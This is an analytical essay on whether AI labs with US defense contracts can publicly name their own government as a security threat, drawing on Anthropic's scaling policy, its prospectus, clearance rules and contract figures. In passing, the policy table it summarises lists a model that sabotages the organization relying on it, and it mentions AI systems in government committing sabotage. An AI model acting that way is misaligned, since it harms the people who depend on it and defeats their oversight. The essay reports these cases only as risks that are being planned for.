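# Whether a defense supplier can afford to name its own government as a security threat

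## What does naming one's own government as a threat mean?

AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish documents on how they protect those models and from whom. The attackers in these documents are generally criminals and foreign states. Several laboratories also sell to their own country's military and intelligence agencies, and for most of those discussed here that country is the United States. People disagree about whether such a laboratory could name its own government as a threat and keep that business. Some say no company with defense contracts and security clearances could. Others point to telephone companies, cloud providers and other cleared firms that fought their governments in public and went on selling to them.

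### Terms

A *threat model* states what someone wants to protect, from whom, and against which methods of attack. *Your Security Plan*, a guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, starts with what to protect and from whom, then covers how likely an attack is and how bad a failure would be. EFF's examples of possible adversaries include a boss, a former partner, law enforcement and "your government". EFF adds that some people may want to destroy their list of adversaries once they have finished planning. A laboratory can similarly keep one threat model for its security staff and publish a shorter one. *Naming* means identifying the *home government*, the government of the country where the laboratory is based, in a public document as a possible source of harm to the company or its models.

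*Model weights* are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. The file can run to terabytes, but anyone with unthrottled access could copy it easily, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Anyone with a copy can run the model. In a 2024 report on protecting weights from theft, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, rank attackers by capability. The report identifies 38 distinct lines of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

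A *security framework* is a laboratory's published policy on how it protects its models and against which attackers. The blog ailabwatch quotes a typical commitment from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, to "protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". Read literally, the phrase could cover any state with a capable intelligence service. Whether a reader takes it to include the United States depends on what "adversaries" means.

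A *defense supplier* sells to its country's military or intelligence agencies, directly or through a contractor. Anthropic was one by January 2026. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* that the company had a Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million and that Claude ran in classified networks through partners such as the data company Palantir.

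Classified work also requires a *facility clearance*, the government's decision that a company may handle classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor the company, which cannot apply for itself. The responsible agency must also judge that the company does not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests." The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency issues clearances and monitors whether holders still qualify, according to its *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI*.

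### What a home government could do to a laboratory

A government can use *legal compulsion*, meaning court orders, warrants, directives and statutes, to force a company to hand over data, give access or stay silent. Trade rules can constrain a company just as severely. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions, as Mint reported from Reuters in *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) warned investors that the government can shut the company down.

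The government can also seize a supplier. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) points out that the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property but does not otherwise limit what the government may take. Corporate stock counts as property. In his simplest example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, so the government pays the shareholders $200 million and takes control. This is a hypothesis about what the law permits, and Porcaro does not report a plan to act on it.

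Infiltration is the danger that security frameworks address most directly. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner lists things states have managed to do, including breaking into a phone knowing only its number, tampering with hardware before it reaches the buyer, and planting spies among employees. He is concerned with foreign services, above all China's. He wants the US government to help keep them out, with the National Security Agency (NSA) regularly attacking the laboratories' systems as a test. But the techniques work the same way whoever uses them, and an agency skilled enough to test a laboratory's defenses could presumably get through some of them for its own purposes.

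A government could misuse a supplier's AI without breaking into its systems, since it may already be a customer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies must not use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people. According to The Decoder, he also worried that autonomous weapons might let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

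A government can threaten a company as an intruder, through a court order, or as a customer that misuses the product, and each danger calls for a different defense. Access controls help against an intruder but do little against a valid court order, which the company's own staff would carry out. To guard against misuse by a customer, the company can restrict use by contract or refuse to sell. So a laboratory might have good reason to worry about its government and still find that a list of hackers is the wrong place to name it.

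### Five forms of naming

A company can name its home government as a threat in very different kinds of documents. The table lists the forms from mildest to strongest, and all the examples are invented.

| Form | Invented example |
|---|---|
| A count of data requests in a transparency report | "From January to June, US federal agencies asked us for data on 340 accounts. We supplied it for 290." |
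| A business risk, for investors | "A change in the US government's view of our company could reduce our revenue." |
| A possible misuser of the product | "We will not let any agency, including those of the United States, use our models for mass surveillance." |
| A possible thief, intruder or saboteur, in a security framework | "Our controls must stop intelligence services, including those of the United States, from copying our weights." |
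| The culprit in a particular operation | "We believe that a US intelligence agency copied files from our research network in March." |

A company that publishes a count of government requests isn't accusing anyone, because an agency that arrives with a warrant is doing its job. Naming the government as a risk in a disclosure to investors is slightly closer to an accusation, but the company can point to US securities law, which requires companies that sell stock to the public to disclose the main risks to their business.

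Anthropic has already named its own government to investors as a risk to its business. Its prospectus for a stock-market listing became public on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business. Reuters, which saw the text earlier, reported that the company cited several US government actions that could hurt it, including the June export restrictions. Anthropic also warned that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). According to Politico, as relayed by the Greek outlet Newsbeast in *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, this might include investigations,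 selective enforcement, unfavorable treatment in public procurement, and visa decisions that affect staff.

Warnings of this kind are ordinary among government contractors. SpaceX, for example, told its investors that worse relations with US agencies could harm its business. Anthropic's warning was broader. The company was already in open conflict with the Pentagon and earned less than 1 percent of its revenue from government contracts, so it had less to lose by being candid than a supplier on good terms with the Pentagon would.

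Amodei's essay is an example of the third form. He wrote that there must be "limits to what we allow our governments to do with AI", and published it while Anthropic held its Pentagon contract. The dispute with the Pentagon began within weeks, but it was over the company's refusal to permit certain uses, so it is poor evidence of any harm the essay alone did to the company.

In the fourth form, the company lists its government, a customer, as a possible attacker in a security framework. The statement is still hypothetical, and the company need not believe that an attack is likely. In attribution, the last form, the company says that the government has carried out an attack. That claim requires evidence and may accuse officials of breaking the law, and a secrecy order could forbid the company to publish it. Nearly all of the disagreement about defense suppliers concerns these two forms, especially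 the listing.

### Why a buyer might object

A government that buys AI for military use has to trust the seller for many years. It will want to be told about break-ins, to inspect systems, and to rely on the service in a crisis. If the seller builds controls meant to keep that government out, a procurement officer can fairly ask whether they will also obstruct an inspection or a lawful order. The officer can also ask whether staff who see the customer as a possible attacker will report problems to it promptly.

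A supplier that lists its own government as a threat also groups it with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the state attackers that the security literature names. An official may take this as an insult or a political statement. Anthropic itself objected to such a grouping when the Pentagon proposed to label it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that bars a company's products from specified government contracts. Anthropic protested that the label was "historically reserved for US adversaries". Officials could make much the same objection to a security framework that listed them.

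Security professionals list people as threats because of what they could do, without alleging that they intend to do it. EFF's household example includes roommates and guests as possible adversaries. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked NSA files in 2013, the agency began to require two people to approve sensitive actions. Anne Neuberger, then the agency's chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that it had to accept that trusted insiders could pose real threats. An agency that treats its own cleared staff as a risk has little reason to take offense when a supplier treats the agency as one, but it may still do so, and the supplier has to plan for that.

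### The argument that a laboratory cannot afford it

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The laboratory depends on defense revenue and on clearances.
2. The home government controls both.
3. The government would withdraw them if the laboratory listed it as a threat.
4. The loss would exceed anything the laboratory gained from the listing.
5. So the laboratory cannot name its home government.

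People seem to assume the argument more often than they spell it out in writing. Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to making it in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Commenting on Amodei's call for limits on the ties between AI companies and government, he writes that Amodei is "severely limited here in what he can say out loud". He does not say what limits Amodei, and defense revenue is only one possible reason.

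The second premise is the safest, since the clearance rules are fairly clear about who decides. The third is a prediction about officials, and the rules contain support for both sides. The stated grounds for revoking a clearance are that a company cannot or will not protect classified information, or cannot follow the security requirements, and a sentence in a published threat model meets neither condition. But the "unacceptable risk" test is a matter of judgment, and an agency can also invalidate a clearance, for which the regulation sets out no grounds. A company whose clearance is invalidated may not bid on new classified contracts, though it may continue existing work if the customer agrees. Officials could also avoid that paperwork by buying from another supplier next time.

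How far the other premises hold depends on the company, and they don't support a conclusion this strong. If the loss exceeds the gain, naming the government as a threat is a bad decision, but it is still possible. The strong claim is that no defense supplier can name its government and remain a supplier. One firm that did so and kept its contracts would refute it. The weaker claim is that a supplier loses more by naming its government than by staying silent. The same firm would not refute that claim, because a firm can lose more than it gains and still stay in business.

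Consider a hypothetical laboratory that earns $10 billion a year, including $100 million from defense. Suppose that listing its own government as a threat raises its chance of losing the defense income from 10 to 30 percent. The added expected cost is $20 million a year, or 0.2 percent of revenue. If there is also a 5 percent chance that nervous commercial customers withdraw $2 billion of business, the expected cost rises by another $100 million, five times as much. Whether a laboratory with a small defense business can afford the listing therefore depends mostly on whether the government's displeasure spreads to other buyers, which Anthropic told investors might happen.

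The gain from naming the government also needs an estimate. Naming it could reassure foreign customers and employees, and would commit the laboratory publicly to defenses it might otherwise neglect. If the laboratory can build the same defenses under an *actor-neutral threat model*, which ranks attackers by capability and names no country, then naming the government adds less, and even modest harm from doing so could outweigh the gain.

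### The reply, and its missing step

The reply has the same structure:

1. Telephone companies, cloud providers and other cleared firms have resisted their governments in public.
2. They walled off their government work from the rest of the company, a practice called *compartmentalization*, and kept the business.
3. An AI laboratory stands in much the same position toward its government as those firms did.
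4. So a laboratory can name its home government and keep the business.

The first premise is about resisting a government, while the conclusion is about naming it as a threat. A company resists when it refuses or contests a particular demand. It names when it publishes a statement that the government is a possible source of harm. It can do either without the other. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon over two uses of Claude, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans, but said in the same statement that it supported every other lawful national-security use. It treated the department as a customer with whom it disagreed. A company that obeys every warrant and then publishes how many it received names its government, in the mildest form, without resisting it.

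It is hard to guess whether a government would be angrier at a supplier for resisting its demands or for naming it as a threat. Resistance denies officials something they want, sometimes urgently, while a line in a security framework denies them nothing. But a dispute over a demand ends when a court rules or the parties settle, and government lawyers are used to both. A listing lasts as long as the document stays up, and officials have no demand they could drop to get it removed.

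Refusing a government's demand is different from naming that government as a threat, which weakens both sides' precedents. A telephone company that fought an order and kept its contracts might still have lost them if it had called the government an attacker. Similarly, the government's treatment of Anthropic after its refusal doesn't show how it would have reacted to being named in the company's security framework. The two acts are not fully separate in that case, though, because Nolan reports that a federal district court found in August 2026 that the government had retaliated against the company in violation of its free-speech rights. A better test would be a supplier that listed its government as an attacker when the two were not in a dispute, and whose later contracts outsiders could follow.

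## Do AI labs' public documents name their own government?

Anthropic has not publicly named the US government as a security threat, so its case does not test whether a supplier can afford to do so. Its current security framework lists no country as an attacker, including the United States and China. The prospectus for its stock-market listing attributes a good deal of harm to the US government, but that harm comes from officials using their official powers, and the warnings about break-ins mention states only in general. Other American labs' frameworks have been just as general about who the attackers are.

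### Whom Anthropic's framework covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its central table lists capabilities that AI models might develop, with Anthropic's own plans for each and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry. The attackers described in the table become stronger as the models become more capable.

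| What a model can do | Attackers in the industry recommendations | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams, including opportunistic thieves of model weights | Keep or improve its existing protections |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses |
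| Sabotage the organization that relies on it | The model itself | Report on its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Automate or greatly speed up research, especially AI research | Users with the backing of "top-tier states", and malicious insiders | Research security against "the world's best-resourced attackers", and log all critical development work |

Any sensible list of top-tier states would include the United States, so on a plain reading the home government is in scope. But Anthropic does not define the phrase and uses it only in the industry recommendations, which it says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following. Its own plan is worded about as broadly, but the plan is to do research, which may not produce a working defense.

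Anthropic also says that a laboratory's security should match the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Actors that have accepted such a regime therefore need not treat each other as threats to their weights, whatever their nationality. Taken literally, this rule would have a laboratory plan for attacks by a US agency outside the regime but not by a Chinese laboratory inside it. Anthropic probably had rival developers in mind, and it does not apply the rule to any government.

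The insiders in the last row include a company's chief executive, and Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop even that person from getting around the company's internal rules on using its models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes changes to the policy along with the officer responsible for it, and he has presumably accepted being listed. Nobody takes this as an accusation, because he had a say in the text and the concern is clearly his level of access. A government agency has no say in the text and could reasonably wonder what the company thinks of it.

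The policy does mention government, but in friendlier roles. Anthropic plans to tell policymakers how a model might help someone build new weapons, so officials can detect such attempts early. It suggests that national regulators might one day judge developers' safety arguments. It also warns that AI systems used in government could eventually commit sabotage there.

A public document may also be less complete than the private one behind it. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months and may remove material to comply with national-security restrictions or contracts. It promises to disclose the existence of each redaction and to show the full text to at least 200 employees. Outside reviewers may criticize the report but must keep national-security matters confidential. No evidence suggests that any redacted passage concerns the US government, but outsiders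 can't infer from the published text that Anthropic's private threat model omits the government.

Before 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on numbered sets of safeguards. In the 2025 versions, Anthropic committed to protecting weights from state-level attackers once its models could dramatically speed up AI research. The 2026 rewrite turned that commitment into a recommendation for the industry. A lower set, called ASL-3, covered theft of weights by non-state attackers, according to a summary in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) narrowed that set further. It had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all "state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's record of changes, which describes the revision as minor. The standard therefore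 no longer covered an employee under pressure from either Chinese or American intelligence.

### Other laboratories and the threat reports

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It sets security levels that follow RAND's ranking of attackers by capability. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI promised to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its model. The promise did not cover theft by any state, including the United States. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, mainly covers which abilities make a model dangerous and which safeguards must be in place before release. None of these documents listed the US government as an attacker. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from internal and external parties, but it does not require them to say who those parties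 are.

AI labs name governments much more readily when they report actual misuse of their products. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts belonging to hackers linked to the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says in its prospectus that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating Claude Code, its programming tool. The group tried to get into about 30 targets worldwide and succeeded in a few cases.

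AI labs' threat reports name four rival states but never the labs' own government. This doesn't prove a double standard, because the reports cover only operations that someone detected, and a company needs evidence to accuse anybody. Outsiders can't tell whether US agencies don't abuse the models, whether they do and the labs miss it, or whether the labs see it and keep quiet.

What a lab reports also depends on how it defines misuse. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), the founders of Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that they already work with the federal government and US allies on tasks such as "cybersecurity, and intelligence collection". A Chinese intelligence service that spies with Claude breaks the terms of use, but an American one may be a paying customer acting within its contract. Anthropic would have no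 reason to include that customer in a report on misuse, even if it were willing to offend the government.

### Did the omission come before the defense work?

Anthropic left its government out of its framework before announcing that it would supply US defense agencies. If laboratories did this to protect defense contracts, they should have started once they had such contracts, or at least wanted them. The first version of Anthropic's policy, which the company dates to September 19, 2023, mentioned states as attackers but singled out no country. Nearly 14 months later, in November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud division announced that they would supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies.

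The dates also suggest that defense business does not explain OpenAI's silence about its own government. The company published its framework in December 2023, while its usage policies still banned military uses outright. It dropped the blanket ban in January 2024, and the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. Google, however, won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, well before its laboratory published a framework, so defense business remains a possible reason for Google's silence.

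The test is weaker than it looks, even for Anthropic and OpenAI. A company may write its policies with future customers in mind, and in 2023 both companies could guess that governments would want to buy AI. A company may also leave its government off the list for one reason and later keep it off for another. Anthropic did not yet sell to the military when it first left its government off, but it still may not have felt free to add it in 2025.

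Anthropic lost most of its federal business in 2026, which allows a second test. In February the president ordered agencies to stop using its models. The company has revised its policy four times since, on April 2, April 29, May 26 and July 8. Its published notes on the first three revisions mention no new attackers, and the July text still names no country. Anthropic had much less federal business to protect by then, which weakens the explanation that it stayed silent only to protect its contracts. It still had reasons for caution, because it was asking the courts to overturn its supply-chain risk designation and the Commerce Department could restrict its exports. But those reasons would apply even to a company with no defense contracts.

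### Other reasons to leave the government out

One explanation is that a government with legal powers has little need to steal a model's weights. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that the Pentagon openly threatened to obtain a version of Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production for national defense. The Biden administration had used the Act in 2023 to demand safety information from AI laboratories. Securing the weights would not have protected Anthropic against the Pentagon's threat.

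Freedom Bunker recounts a 2021 memo in which the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden how it had used location data from Americans' smartphones. Its analysts had searched the data without a warrant in five investigations over two and a half years. The agency had bought the data commercially, so it had neither gone to court nor broken into anything. This supports the view that the home government doesn't belong on a list of thieves, but it also suggests that officials don't always choose the route with the most oversight.

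Laboratories may also avoid promising a defense they can't deliver. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the reasons for the 2026 rewrite, says that some safeguards are difficult for one company to achieve alone. An unofficial summary, Learn Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes RAND's judgment that strong protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will require help from the national security community. A company that publicly promised to keep out the NSA or China's best intelligence services would probably be promising too much. This is a reason for modesty about all states, but it can't explain why a laboratory would name some of them and leave out its own.

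The need for help explains that difference better. A laboratory that needs American agencies' help to defend itself against foreign intelligence services has a reason not to antagonize those agencies, even if it sells them nothing. As in the argument about defense revenue, the laboratory has something to lose, but here it is warnings and advice instead of money. Laboratories without defense contracts should speak more freely if revenue is what matters, but should be just as quiet if they depend on the agencies for information. The most useful comparison would be a developer with no military customers and no help from its country's intelligence services.

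Finally, the people who write these documents may not think of their own government as hostile. In the founders' letter at the front of its prospectus, Anthropic warns that "authoritarian governments" may use AI to build surveillance states, and says it will work with "free societies" as a counterweight. Alex Randall, a researcher at the Center for Humane Technology and former adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, objected in UnHerd that the danger extends beyond foreign dictatorships. According to Freedom Bunker's summary of his argument, states could once read only as much of what they collected as they could pay people to read, and AI removes that limit for every government. East Germany's secret police, for example, kept files on a third of the population but never had enough officers to go through them.

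Anthropic's founders evidently don't regard democratic governments as harmless. The company's usage policy prohibits "mass surveillance, including mass domestic surveillance", and according to the prospectus, holding to that rule has cost it revenue. In another passage, quoted by Nolan, the company says that AI could concentrate power "both within and between countries". The founders worry about what a government might do with the product, which is a matter for the terms of use, but they give no sign of expecting a US agency to steal it.

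The strongest of these explanations seems to be that the government has lawful ways to get what it wants, because in 2026 officials threatened to use one after Anthropic refused them something. Defense revenue may well add to the silence, but it isn't needed to explain Anthropic's framework, which never named anyone.

### What Anthropic told investors about its government

Anthropic was far more specific in its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public.

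Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes a draft from before the public filing, while Stanciuc and Freedom Bunker describe the public one. Between them they report these disclosures:

| Part of the US government | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| The president | Ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its models |
| Defense Department | Designated it a supply-chain risk, and suggested that it could use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its limits on use |
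| Commerce Department | Restricted exports of two models in June, and could do so again |
| Federal Trade Commission | Is conducting an inquiry |
| White House | Has a framework for AI models before their release |
| Officials who enforce rules, award contracts or issue visas | Could treat the company worse than others |

Only Freedom Bunker, which is not a strong source, reports the prospectus's statement about the Defense Production Act, but Fortune had reported the threat itself in February.

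According to Stanciuc, Anthropic never names Donald Trump or his administration in the public filing, and refers instead to "criticism from influential political figures". The draft that Reuters saw did mention an order by "the president". The company seems to have mentioned the office when it had an official act to describe, without naming the man who held it. It also warned that it could face enforcement that rivals in a similar position would escape. This suggests that officials might apply the law unfairly, which goes well beyond the usual warning that rules may change. Anthropic said that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue.

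Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events". Nolan reports that it also warned that the dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. That could happen even if Anthropic wins in court.

The prospectus deals with thieves and spies separately. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that nation-states, state-sponsored groups or its own insiders could gain access to its data and models. Someone could take a job there under a false identity, or outsiders could pressure an employee to share secrets. A US agency is capable of all this, and "nation-states", read literally, includes the United States. But China is the only state that press accounts of the filing connect with a hacking operation.

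### Does the prospectus warn of nationalization?

Commentators have disagreed about whether Anthropic disclosed the risk that the government would try to seize control of the company. Nolan put "possible nationalization" in the heading of her passage on political risks. Two weeks later, Porcaro wrote that the prospectus "may be missing" that risk.

Nolan and Porcaro may mean different things. Fortune's February article said that compelling a company to make a product, as opposed to handing over information, "comes closer to nationalization". A warning about the Defense Production Act could therefore justify Nolan's heading without mentioning government ownership, which is what concerns Porcaro. This explanation is a guess. Porcaro's "may" also leaves room for a passage that he missed or thought too vague to count.

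Porcaro's concern comes from Anthropic's unusual shares. The company explains on the cover of its prospectus that a trust holding its Class T stock can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the founders will hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Neither class carries economic rights, so a government that took only these shares would control Anthropic without buying the stock that holds nearly all of its value.

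The Constitution would still require just compensation for the seized shares, but Porcaro thinks the amount might be far below the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to list, because those shares pay their holders nothing. Ordinary shareholders would keep their stock in a company that the government now ran. He expects complications, including lawsuits, departing engineers and judges who might not accept such a new method, and he thinks a seizure is unlikely soon. Anthropic has told investors all the facts about the share classes on which his argument depends, but he finds no warning that a government might use them.

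### Why silence would be expensive

US securities law gives a company strong reasons to disclose this kind of danger. Item 105 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K requires a company that registers shares to discuss the material factors that make the investment risky. The Supreme Court explained in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and the size of its effect.

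Even an improbable seizure could therefore be material to a very large company. If investors saw a 0.5 percent chance of a government takeover that would cost them half of a $1.4 trillion valuation, their expected loss would be $3.5 billion. These figures are invented, and courts do not apply the materiality test as a formula.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement leaves out a material fact that the rules require. They generally need not prove the company meant to deceive. Their damages are based on how far the share price fell from what they paid, capped at the offering price, minus any part of the fall that the company can show had another cause. If they bought 50 million shares at $100, and the price fell to $70 when the government acted on a danger the company had not disclosed, the claim could reach $1.5 billion. Directors and the banks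 that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

Courts have also found it misleading to describe something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. The federal appeals court that covers California did so in a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over its failure to disclose a security flaw. By October 2026 the president's order, the Pentagon's designation and the export restrictions had all happened. Anthropic had to disclose them, which meant naming the government responsible, and could hardly have written that some government might someday restrict its products.

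Securities law pushed Anthropic to name its own government for what it had done openly, but gave it a reason to keep its warning about break-ins vague. If Anthropic warned only of Chinese hackers and an American agency copied its weights, investors could complain that they had not been told of the risk. A warning about nation-states covers both. So Anthropic's lawyers would have a reason not to name the United States in that passage even if the company had no government customers and no fear of offending anyone.

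### A business risk and an attacker

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has far closer ties to the military than Anthropic. It said that if its relations with US agencies worsened, it could lose existing contracts and miss new ones, according to a Reuters report relayed in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. The risk factors in its filing fill 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15 percent, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's fill 93 of 335 pages, or 28 percent.

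Officials would find little to resent in SpaceX's warning, which amounts to saying that the government is an important customer. Anthropic's disclosures are more awkward because they describe government actions that the company is challenging in court as unlawful. But officials have less reason to object to either filing than to a hostile sentence in a security framework, because the filings list the government alongside competitors, power shortages and lawsuits. Every company that goes public warns of many dangers, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News.

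No one requires an AI lab to say in its security framework that its own government might steal from it. Once the lab is a public company, shareholders might sue over a misleading framework, but one that refers to top-tier states without naming any is not obviously misleading. Because the statement would be voluntary, a procurement officer could reasonably ask why the lab made it.

The two kinds of statement also create different expectations of the company. When Anthropic tells investors that the Commerce Department might restrict its exports again, it warns them of a possible loss and need not do more. If it listed US intelligence agencies as possible thieves, readers would want to know which controls were meant to stop them. They might ask whether engineers who work on government systems can reach the weights, or whether the company watches for employees who secretly report to an agency.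 If the company answered, it would be telling the government, which is also its customer, how it guards against government theft. If it refused, it would have offended the government without showing anyone that its models were safer.

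## How much do AI labs depend on defense revenue and clearances?

Most AI labs earn very little from defense. Anthropic says government contracts make up less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, and OpenAI's and Google's published agreements are small compared with their sales. Labs face a greater risk from losing customers who hold defense contracts, or from an order that takes their products off the market. Clearances matter for classified work, but the clearance rules do not forbid a company from describing its own government as a threat.

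### The agreements

The largest awards with published values date from the summer of 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The labs agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on contract papers that the outlet sued to obtain.

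In 2026 the Pentagon extended this work to classified networks. xAI's agreement dates to February, according to a letter from US Senator Warren (2026) to the defense secretary. OpenAI signed on February 27, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). On May 1 the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with eight companies in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection.

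| Date | Lab | Agreement | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Begins supporting US military users | None |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Offers Claude to defense and intelligence agencies with Palantir and Amazon | None |
| November 2024 | Meta | Opens its Llama models to US defense agencies and their contractors | Free to download |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Works on drone defense with the weapons maker Anduril | None |
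| May 2025 | Meta | Develops military headsets with Anduril | None |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Builds prototypes for the Pentagon | Up to $200 million |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, xAI | Build prototypes for the Pentagon | Up to $200 million each |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Provides AI platform training to US Cyber Command | Up to $3.5 million |
| February 2026 | xAI, OpenAI | Extend their work to classified networks | None |
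| May 2026 | Google, OpenAI, SpaceX | Join the eight-company agreements for classified networks | None |

The Cyber Command figure comes from *HB00012690001*, a record in HigherGov's commercial contract database. OpenAI and xAI also entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, with OpenAI on another company's team, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Neither lab is guaranteed any of that money.

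These deals also made each lab easier to replace. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems in February 2026. By May the Pentagon had eight suppliers. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". An official who wants to punish a lab has to weigh what the military would lose, which by May was probably much less.

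### A ceiling is not revenue

A ceiling is the most the government may pay under an agreement. The government commits money in smaller amounts, and the company earns it by doing the work. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a value of $200,000,000 for OpenAI's prototype agreement, of which the department committed only $1,999,998, or 1 percent, at signing. *HQ08832590012*, the record for that agreement in HigherGov's database, still showed $2.0 million committed in March 2026. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* shows the same initial commitment to Anthropic, but that record was last updated in August 2025.

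The true totals may be higher. The Pentagon releases contract data late, and The Intercept found that later versions of the contracts added deliverables, which the government redacted. The classified-network agreements are even harder to value, because the Pentagon did not say how much it was paying the companies, "if anything", as Breaking Defense put it.

An agreement may also be worth more to a lab than a small first payment suggests. US law allows an agency to follow a successful prototype with a production contract without holding a new competition, provided the original award was competitive. So a lab that lost a $2 million commitment might also lose its best chance at a much larger contract, though that would be a loss of future sales rather than current revenue.

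Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 GSA (2025), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 each. GSA has since moved to discounted prices based on use, so agencies that use ChatGPT heavily could now become sizable customers. OpenAI reports that more than a million government employees already have access.

### Defense as a share of revenue

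Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, Mint reported, citing Barron's. If government contracts made up less than 1 percent of that, they brought in less than $330 million. The percentage covers contracts with government agencies, so it may leave out some sales for military use through companies such as Palantir.

Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in those nine months came from customers it later found were breaking its rules, according to The Indian Express. It expects that share to fall as it enforces the rules better, so it is prepared to give up more revenue from such customers than it earns from the government.

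Companies that really do depend on the government look quite different:

| Company | Government business | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All government contracts | $33 billion, first nine months of 2026 | Under 1% |
| OpenAI | $100 million a year, if the Pentagon paid the full 2025 ceiling over two years | About $13 billion in 2025 | 0.8% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $100 million a year, on the same assumption | About $400 billion in 2025 | 0.03% |
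| Palantir | $1.9 billion from the US government | $4.5 billion in 2025 | 41% |
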